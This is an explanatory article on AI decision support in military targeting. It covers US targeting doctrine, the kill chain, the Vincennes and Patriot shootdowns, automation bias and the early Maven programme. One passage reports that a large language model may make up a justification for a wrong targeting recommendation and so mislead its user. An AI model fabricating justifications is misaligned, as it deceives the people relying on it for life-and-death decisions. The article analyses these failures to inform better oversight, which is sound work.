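# Integrating AI decision support into real-time military command and targeting

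## How a military strike is decided and where AI fits in

A military decision-support system is software that gathers information and presents findings or recommendations, while a person formally decides. Armed forces have used such software for decades, for instance to pick out aircraft in air defence. Older systems follow fixed rules, while newer ones contain artificial intelligence (AI) that has learned patterns from large amounts of data. Staffs use the newer systems to find targets, match weapons to those targets and draft options for commanders, who may have only minutes to choose.

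Much of the argument about these systems is over what the AI can do, such as whether it can tell a missile launcher from a lorry or write a plan that would work. A rival claim is that results depend more on the data links, workflow, staffing, training and authority to approve a strike. Both claims are easier to judge after seeing how a strike is decided, because AI is used at particular steps and particular people act on its output.

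Targeting is the work of choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. US doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides this work into a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives. Staff develop and rank targets, and planners work out which weapons could affect them. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and fly their missions, and analysts assess the results. The phases can overlap, and other countries' procedures differ in detail.

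### A planned target

Suppose an intelligence analyst sees heavy trucks at a warehouse in satellite images and suspects that the building holds missile launchers. The analyst nominates it as a target, and a target developer (a "targeteer" in US usage) opens an electronic folder on it. The folder holds an identifying number, the evidence for what the building does and, later, the exact aimpoints. The developer must also explain why the warehouse matters. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* bases a target's importance only on what it enables the enemy to do.

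The next step may be target vetting, in which analysts outside the proposing team check that the intelligence behind the target is accurate. In the United States, the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies take part. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes a rule that they should not vet a folder lacking basic notes on collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional because vetting every target would overload the agencies. The commander starts it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve both civilian and military purposes, but does not have to follow the agencies' findings. Selective vetting has a weakness, because the check most likely to catch a mistaken identity depends on somebody already suspecting one.

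In a separate validation step, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire). A legal adviser, called a staff judge advocate, reviews the selection. Commanders also have their own legal duties. Voss's *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* identifies three points at which meeting those duties depends on intelligence: deciding whether the target is a military objective, weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, and taking precautions. If the target folder misidentifies a building, the lawyer's advice can therefore be wrong for that building even when the legal reasoning is sound.

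Staff must also check the target against the no-strike list, which names places protected by the law of war or the rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides these places into a more sensitive category, which includes schools, hospitals, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams, and a less sensitive one, which includes private housing, markets and most power stations. To start a list, staff search a central intelligence database for certain category codes, such as the one for non-military schools, so a school recorded as a barracks will not appear in that search.

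The same instruction requires a check against the latest list before any attack. It also calls for commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old when they estimate civilian harm. The joint force commander may extend that limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no change nearby. According to a footnote, the limit does not imply any standard for updating the database, so staff can meet the imagery rule while relying on an old record of what a building is.

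Meanwhile, a weapons planner works out which weapon, how many and what fuze would produce the desired damage. A trained analyst then prepares the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian harm from a given weapon on a given target. The method has five levels, from an initial look to a casualty estimate. It is based on tables that give each weapon a radius of possible collateral effects. The analyst draws a circle of that radius around the aimpoint and looks for protected places inside it. If there are any, the planner can try a different weapon, fuze or aimpoint. If no such change keeps protected places outside the circle, the analyst estimates casualties, normally from tables of population density.

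The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn commanders against treating the result as "ground truth", because weapons vary, intelligence is incomplete, and people move. The estimate also depends on other people identifying the target correctly. The method's first question is whether anyone has made a positive identification, and the 2015 edition reworded it to make clear that this is not primarily the estimator's job. If the warehouse is really something else, a careful estimate of the harm around it does little to protect the people inside.

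Engagement authority is the power, held by a named commander or delegate, to approve a strike. The 2015 instruction based it partly on estimated casualties. If the estimate exceeded a cut-off in the rules of engagement, the target counted as sensitive and might need approval from the defense secretary or the president. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the outlet that without such a figure, nothing forces a discussion of how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous.

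Once the commander approves the ranked target list, air planners must find an aircraft and crew to strike the warehouse, along with escorts, jamming, tankers and radio frequencies. They publish the plan in an air tasking order, which covers 24 hours of flying. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the whole air planning cycle at 72 hours. Even when the cycle works perfectly, three or four days pass between a headquarters giving guidance and the bomb falling.

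After the strike, analysts make a battle damage assessment. They first determine whether the weapon hit and what it physically broke, and later whether the target can still function. They may recommend another attack. A separate assessment covers civilian harm. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent review, argues that the military tends to treat assessing civilian harm as secondary to preventing it, although assessment is how a force learns from its errors.

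### A fleeting target

Suppose one launcher leaves the warehouse the day before the planned strike. The 72-hour process is too slow to hit it, so the launcher requires what doctrine calls dynamic targeting, as opposed to the deliberate targeting of the building. The two differ in how much time there is to plan, and the U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can schedule attacks on many mobile targets, and a fixed target such as a bridge can become urgent when enemy troops approach it earlier than expected.

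Dynamic targeting follows six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain:

- **Find.** A drone or other sensor picks up a vehicle, and an intelligence analyst judges whether it deserves attention.
- **Fix.** Analysts turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is.
- **Track.** They keep watching. If they lose it, they go back to the fix step and perhaps to the start.
- **Target.** A fires officer (who coordinates artillery and missiles) or an air battle manager (who directs aircraft) proposes a weapon. Staff check the law, the no-strike list, the position of friendly forces and the likely civilian harm. The commander with engagement authority, or a delegate, decides.
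- **Engage.** The order goes to a crew, which fires, while controllers watch for any change that should stop the attack.
- **Assess.** Analysts report what the weapon hit.

Positive identification is part of the fix step. It means establishing what an object is from its appearance, its electronic emissions, and whether it carries a transponder that replies correctly to a friendly radio challenge. In *Guest Post*, an article on US practice, McNeal writes that no strike goes ahead if identification fails, because the law presumes that an object of doubtful status is civilian.

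The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of care to both kinds of targeting, but they accept that a fleeting target may get less detailed study. They also note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps almost by itself, with much shorter coordination. The fourth step tends to take the most time because it involves so many checks. They advise settling as much as possible beforehand, including how much risk the commander will accept. Preparation and delegated authority can therefore save time even without software.

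Dynamic targeting cannot replace planning on a large scale because air forces hold back only a few aircraft for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain that if a commander wants to move strikes on several dozen known targets up to tomorrow, there are too many targets for the alert aircraft and too little time to rewrite the tasking order. One of them saw this problem repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

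### What a decision-support system does

Decision support systems have no single accepted definition. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-enabled decision support system as one that performs all six functions on their list.

| Function | What it means | Example in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collect and connect many kinds of data in near real time | Drone images, intelligence reports and friendly positions feed one map |
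| Generate | Produce findings suited to each user's role | A fires officer receives likely threats, their priority and the unit best placed to engage |
| Enable | Let users build their own displays and workflows | A staff runs weapons planning and legal review in parallel |
| Automate | Carry out routine steps after a decision | Once a person approves, a formatted fire order goes to an artillery unit |
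| Share | Pass information to others, filtered for clearance and bandwidth | An ally receives a target's location without the secret source behind it |
| Interface | Exchange data directly with existing systems | Target data enters the Army's artillery control software without retyping |

AI in the narrow sense does only part of this work. Computer vision, which detects and labels objects in images or video, helps with the find and fix steps. Other models may rank threats or suggest weapons. Much of the rest is moving data between systems and filling in forms, and automating this can save a great deal of time even without sophisticated models. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, combines all six functions.

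Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that access to data was the main obstacle in their two case studies, on ammunition supply and the air planning cycle. Individual units keep much of the data planners need in slides and private spreadsheets. This supports the view that integration matters most, but only partly, because the tools in both studies do not exist yet. The finding is about what would hinder building them and cannot show how they would perform in war.

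*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) contrasts decision support with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. In principle, a human decision separates the two, but a single system can switch from one to the other with a change of mode. For example, operators of the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which US forces deployed in the 1980s, could switch on a function that engaged incoming missiles and aircraft automatically.

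The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons can also blur while a person still approves each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI could turn processes of hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but that speed can make the human decision less meaningful. If an officer has seconds per target, sees only the evidence that the software selected and has no practical way to refuse, the officer still formally approves each strike, but the process differs little from using an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn of this risk, and they distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement when it may weaken it. One way it can do so is through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's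 output without enough checking.

### Model quality and integration design

Model quality is how well the AI component performs its own task, such as recognising a vehicle or drafting a workable plan. Integration design is how armed forces connect that component to data, screens, workflow, staff, training and the authority to decide. Comparing the two requires holding one constant while varying the other.

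In a hypothetical case, a model scans 1,000 trucks, ten of which carry missiles. It flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, or about 50. Analysts with time and independent evidence reject nine in ten of the false alerts, so five harmless trucks go forward as targets. Hurried analysts reject only one in five, so 40 go forward. With a better model, whose false alarm rate is 1 per cent, the hurried analysts receive about ten false alerts and pass eight, which is still more than the unhurried analysts pass with the worse model.

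In this example, careful checking of the weaker model lets through five errors, while hurried checking of the stronger one lets through eight. If the stronger model's false alarm rate fell to half a per cent, the hurried team would let through only four. Whether the model or the checking matters more depends on how much the models differ, how much the checking differs, and whether a better model makes people check less, so it can't be determined from the definitions alone.

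A useful test for real failures is to ask which repair would have prevented them. Some common cases sort as follows:

- **Stale data.** If a model correctly labels an old image, or correctly retrieves an outdated record, the fault lies in integration design. A better model given the same input would return the same answer.
- **A badly calibrated confidence score.** Scores are well calibrated if detections marked 90 per cent turn out right about nine times in ten. If they are right six times in ten, that is a fault of model quality. If the score is sound but the screen hides it, or nobody has taught operators to read it, the fault is integration.
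- **The alert threshold.** Staff choose how high a score must be before an alert appears. The model is the same at every setting, so this is integration.
- **Unfamiliar surroundings.** A vision model trained on desert images may fail in snow. The drop in accuracy is a matter of model quality, while the decision to field it there without a test belongs to integration.

Other failures are hard to attribute to the operator or the machine alone. A separate CSET report on these systems treats the two as a single system. The reason it gives is that a large language model (AI trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and draft plans) may make up a justification for a wrong recommendation, which makes its user more likely to accept it. The made-up justification is a defect of the model, but it causes harm by misleading the user. Where either a better model or better checking would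 have prevented the failure, both share the blame. Some questions, such as what the enemy will do next, involve uncertainty that neither a better model nor better checking can remove.

### What counts as a good result

Five outcomes matter in judging such a system, and improving one can worsen another. Speed is the time from detection or guidance to a strike. Accuracy covers both identifying the target correctly and hitting the chosen point. A guided bomb can land within a metre of its aimpoint on a building that analysts have misidentified. Civilian harm can result from that error, but also from a correct decision, if people enter the area after casualties are estimated or if the estimate is too low. Estimates can also be too high. Defense Daily reported an argument for recalibrating the US method in both directions, because overestimates of casualties restrict commanders needlessly and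 underestimates put civilians at risk.

The risk of friendly fire, an attack on one's own or allied forces, depends heavily on whether the system has data on where those forces are. A model may recognise a type of vehicle perfectly but have no information about who is driving it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a commander to accept more risk when striking fleeting targets but require some safeguard to stay in place.

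The last outcome is military effect, meaning what the strike contributes to the commander's objective. According to the same doctrine, a mission can hit the designated target on time and still fail to achieve its objective. Speed can even reduce military effect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that artillery units that find and engage targets faster will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too.

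## Shootdowns by the Vincennes and by Patriot crews, 1988–2005

Some of the best-documented failures of military decision support involve Aegis and Patriot, two older, rule-based air defence systems. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading mostly accurate data. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after accepting wrong data. The two cases suggest different remedies, because the Vincennes crew trusted its system too little while the Patriot crews trusted theirs too much.

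### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's computers had recorded the radar data and the button presses at many of the consoles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared that record with the crew's testimony. The two differ on most of the points that made the aircraft look hostile.

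| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | Mode III, code 6760, for the whole flight | Mode II, code 1100, which the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude at firing | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Path | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Off the usual airliner track and turning to attack |

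The F-14 label came from a quirk of the equipment. Civilian and military transponders both use Mode III, but only military ones can reply with a Mode II code. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and queried it through a separate unit, but selecting an aircraft on that unit did not make the query follow it. The supervisor didn't change the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the unit kept querying the airfield after the airliner had left. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, and the investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The supervisor announced an F-14, although Aegis itself never attached the military code to the airliner.

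The altitude error is harder to explain. The four large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. It appeared as a number on individual consoles, with no indication of whether it was rising or falling. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. Without one, operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during combat.

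The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, was reporting the aircraft's range and altitude over an internal voice circuit. The captain received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then, in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending. The investigators considered that he might have read out the range, which was falling, instead of the altitude.

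Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously bend evidence to fit what they expect. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark the year before. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots was throwing books and equipment off the desks. The false picture persisted after the battle, when Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

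The crew may also have looked up the wrong aircraft because of a change in track numbers, the labels that ships use to share radar contacts. The Vincennes first called the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that another American ship had given it. A British ship then used 4474 for an American aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. According to Ding, evidence that Captain Kristen Dotterway gathered suggests that crew members asked the computer about 4474 and received data on the American aircraft, which was coming in to land on a carrier.

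Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had held the number 4131 at once. But someone could still have entered the airliner's old number, 4474. The team's timeline shows that one operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. That is close to the 445 and 450 knots that two others later remembered for the airliner. This fits Dotterway's account, but the timeline does not show the operator passing the figures on.

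Staffing removed a check that might have caught any of these errors. Captain Will Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the seat beside him as an adviser, which left an inexperienced officer at the console normally used to coordinate air defence. The adviser also had to handle the radio to headquarters. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the adviser's readout would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser testified that he had reacted to trusted colleagues and not to the data. Meanwhile, the inexperienced officer kept pressing the wrong buttons and getting a prompt to select a weapon. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the firing key.

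One officer stood up and suggested that the aircraft was commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators thought the aircraft was a flight carrying pilgrims, and the captain judged it harmless. The Sides' crew had simpler equipment and judged correctly, but they were not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for them.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's data, he might not have fired. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that either the F-14 label or the altitude was decisive, because the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" anyway. Crowe was arguing that nobody aboard was culpable, which is easier to defend if the errors changed nothing.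 Even so, local orders told crews to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, so the airliner was already labeled hostile before anyone misread the data.

### The Navy's research on stress and displays

Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the query unit follow the selected aircraft, and having some practice targets fly the way airliners do. Crist ordered a correction to the rule about tracks from Iran. The defense secretary and Crowe promised new displays and psychological testing for operators and disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

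Fogarty also asked for research on stress in ships with complex command systems. The Navy studied this in the 1990s through a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers began with how experienced officers make decisions. Officers mostly recognise a situation as a familiar type or build a story that explains the evidence, and rarely compare a list of options.

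The team then built a prototype display around those habits. One panel plotted a contact's altitude and range over time, so that officers could see when it was climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a contact, and the assumptions behind it. Both addressed problems the Vincennes crew had faced. An officer who thought the contact was an F-14 would see the conflicting evidence without having to look for it.

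In *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996), Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins tested the prototype with eight teams of expert naval officers. The teams worked through simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast, using their existing system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, they spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

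The test changed the display but not the radar, so it is fairly direct evidence that integration design affects performance. However, eight teams is a small sample, and taking more defensive actions against real threats does not necessarily mean sparing more harmless aircraft. The result supports better displays in general but does not show that this one would have prevented the shootdown of Flight 655.

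### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The ground-based Patriot system needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

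Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, helped show early on that its automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The Army initially advised against using it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Afterward, the Army had great confidence in the mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against relying on it, but could not persuade the system's developers.

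The first Patriot shootdown was of a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friendly transponder reply. According to a passage from the British inquiry, reposted in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

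The shootdown also depended on two other failures. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's transponder was not working, probably because of a power failure, although it seemed normal to the crew. The battery was also cut off from its headquarters because some of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. Reports describe the battery as "autonomous", meaning that it was working alone, not that it was firing automatically.

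The battery's newly trained operators had about a minute to decide and no headquarters to consult. They had the software's label and a missing transponder reply that seemed to confirm it. The missing reply was not independent confirmation, because it was one of the reasons for the label. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* reproduces the inquiry's full list of contributory factors, which also includes training, firing doctrine and the routing of aircraft.

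Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt. Commanders had meanwhile told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

About a week after the F-16 incident, that safeguard failed. Patriot radars operating close together interfered with one another and produced a false missile track. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. While searching for a missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot. Hawley believes the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode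 or forgot under pressure.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. In its published summary, the board concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also found that the equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, and that the force could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The identification problem had already appeared in training exercises, and Ding quotes the board as "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

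Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the board still called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements therefore hit friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 by including the F-16. Both figures leave out the friendly aircraft that batteries tracked and correctly did not fire on, so neither is an error rate for the software.

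### Who had authority to fire

On the Vincennes, standing orders allowed only the captain and the tactical action officer to release weapons, and Rogers turned the firing key himself. He had also asked the regional task force for approval, and it agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The task force had no usable live data link, so it relied on the ship's reports, which misidentified the aircraft as an F-14. A second approval adds little protection when the person giving it has no independent information.

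The warnings had a similar weakness. The ship addressed them to an "unidentified aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter" on a given course, and investigators later found that they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The ship sent some on the civilian emergency frequency, but the airliner's pilots were probably too busy with the climb to listen.

Patriot batteries normally worked under Air Force control, but crews could decide for themselves to fire in self-defence. When their software misidentified a friendly jet as a threat to the battery, the error also gave them the authority to fire. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* contrasts Patriot with Aegis to illustrate automation bias that comes from an organisation's policies and procedures. According to Hawley, the Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system without question. Aegis crews relied on their own judgement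 to identify aircraft.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. That prevented another mistaken shot, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission to fire. The restriction effectively put Patriot out of use, and it was lucky that no more Iraqi missiles came.

The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and began training operators on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the software's labels. But it did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors kept appearing in tests, especially when events departed from the script. His account is partly personal, and he had an interest in showing that his own warning had been right. But the Armed Forces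 Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the Army Research Laboratory's project began because the general in charge of air defence was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation".

### Theories of crews and automation

Two decades before the Patriot shootdowns, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the position Patriot crews would be in. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew mainly on industrial plants and aircraft, observes that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which is usually watching for rare failures and taking over when they happen. People are bad at watching for long periods, and they lose the skills they need to take over because they seldom use them.

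Bainbridge also argued that if engineers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person, a person cannot check that decision in real time. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most investment in training. After 1991, the Army instead reduced both the training and the experience of Patriot crews.

The Vincennes fits this theory less well. Aegis did not recommend firing, and the crew believed each other over its accurate data. Telling operators to be more sceptical of software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved Flight 655 and could have made that error more likely.

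Another approach ranks how much a machine does by itself. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed ten levels of automation. At the fifth, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At the sixth, it acts unless a person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, as in Patriot's automatic mode. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) pointed out that a system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

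That separation explains why approval is a weak safeguard against a bad classification. Switching Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic mode changes who starts the firing but not how the software analyses the radar data, so an operator would have seen the Tornado labelled as a missile in either mode. Keeping the launchers on standby had the same limitation, because it required a person to act before a launch but left the false track on the screen.

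Sociotechnical theory treats people and equipment as parts of one system that designers should plan together. It grew out of research in British coal mines after the Second World War, where Trist and Bamforth (1951) found that new machinery performed worse than expected, partly because it broke up the miners' working groups. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Hollnagel and Woods (1983) applied a similar idea to computers and their operators, arguing that researchers should study how well the two perform together. On the Vincennes, the computer had the correct altitude, but the captain was given a wrong one. Separate tests of the radar and of the captain's judgement, using the information he was given, would have revealed no fault.

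Ding includes the people who commission and write the software as part of the system. The Pentagon usually fixed the requirements first and let operators try the product only near the end, when changes were expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the Aegis requirements with the designers in a single meeting of a few hours. Before the shootdown, government auditors had also gathered evidence that Aegis tests were unrealistic because crews could guess when the mock attacks would come and from where.

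This is good evidence that the faults began early, but the evidence that a different process would have prevented them is weaker. Ding's main contrast is with the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Engineers repaired it within 12 hours using advice from its users, but it did not have to tell an airliner from a fighter.

### Faults in the technology

A large gap in the design of Aegis probably contributed to the loss of the airliner, along with failures by people and procedures. Crowe wrote that Aegis "performed as designed", and its recordings were accurate, but it could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. A sensor that reliably distinguished an Airbus from an F-14 would probably have saved the airliner, even with the same screens, inexperienced officer and stress.

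Technical faults are plainer with Patriot. The software misclassified the Tornado, and the radars produced a missile that did not exist. Asking which repair would have prevented each loss gives several answers:

- **Tornado.** Narrower missile criteria, a working transponder or possibly a link to headquarters could each have prevented it. The criteria are the nearest thing in a rule-based system to the quality of a model. Taking worldwide criteria to Kuwait without adjusting them was a failure of integration.
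- **F/A-18.** Radars that did not interfere with one another would have prevented it. So would an order that did not depend on remembering which mode the batteries were in.

An earlier Patriot failure was more technical, and no operator overruled the system or trusted it too much in a panic. In 1991 a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in Patriot's software had grown during continuous use until the system could no longer track the missile precisely. But Ding notes that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, which they gave low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

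These cases show that poor integration can turn accurate data into a disaster and can let a known fault go uncorrected. They cannot show that integration matters more than the technology, since investigators chose them because they ended badly, and in most of them fixing either one might have been enough. Later experiments on automation bias can vary one factor at a time, which no accident inquiry can do.

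Patriot used fixed rules rather than a learned model, so an engineer could have read its missile criteria before the war and worked out that a descending jet with a dead transponder would meet them. Nobody can read a neural network's criteria that way, so its users have to discover such errors by testing, and they may not think to test the case that matters.

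## Project Maven and the Maven Smart System, 2017–2024

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought neural networks into American targeting, did much of its testing in wars. It began in 2017 with software that labelled objects in drone video. By 2024 it had produced the Maven Smart System, which lets staff take a target from detection to strike on one screen.

The programme's budget is secret, and for years reporters have been unable to get its records through freedom-of-information requests. Much of the public record therefore comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who conducted hundreds of interviews for a 2026 book on the project. In the review *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) finds the book even-handed but says Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a selective view.

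### More video than analysts could watch

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed around the clock, and some footage was never watched because there were too few trained analysts. The size of the backlog is not public, but *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a commercial comparison. Maxar's chief technology officer estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the satellite company's images.

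Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until late 2021, also complained that staff used to spend, as he recalled, about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. Those figures are an impression rather than a measurement, but they point to a problem that recognition software does not solve. In 2011, several years before he turned to AI, Cukor had helped bring a data platform made by Palantir to Afghanistan. It combined records from different sources and revealed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

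Maven began with drone video. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year. The official purpose was to sort footage, but Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a book excerpt, that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects.

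### Training the models and fielding them in Somalia

To train a computer vision model, people mark and name the objects in thousands of images, and the training process adjusts the model until its labels match theirs. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Maven's first models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia, as Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

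An image-recognition model learns whatever distinguishes an object from its background in its training images. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets caused similar problems. The usual remedy is to collect and label images from the new place and retrain the model, but a force deployed at short notice may not have time to do this.

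The Maven team took its first algorithms to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The armed services were also resisting the project, and someone on the team knew a commander there.

The software worked so badly that the operators disconnected it. It assessed each frame of video separately, so the marker around a vehicle disappeared whenever the model missed the vehicle in one frame and returned when the model detected it again, which analysts found distracting. The software also marked everything it could recognise, whether or not it was of interest, and it fitted poorly with the base's older computers.

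Maven then sent someone who understood drone video analysis to work among the analysts. This person persuaded them to try the algorithms again and helped adjust how the detections appeared. One choice was whether to draw a box around a person or cover the person with a blob. A blob could hide a weapon or anything else carried on one shoulder, and a more accurate model would not have solved that problem.

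Maven's first success came during a live raid, when an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Such a tool can still be useful if analysts have time to dismiss the false alerts, because finding one hidden person may outweigh many errors.

Cukor defended sending minimally tested software to war, arguing that only battlefield use would improve it and teach a new generation of troops when to trust it. The Somalia episode partly supports his argument, because analysts discovered the flickering and the blobs once they tried to use the software. But they could probably have found the same faults by watching recorded footage rather than during a raid.

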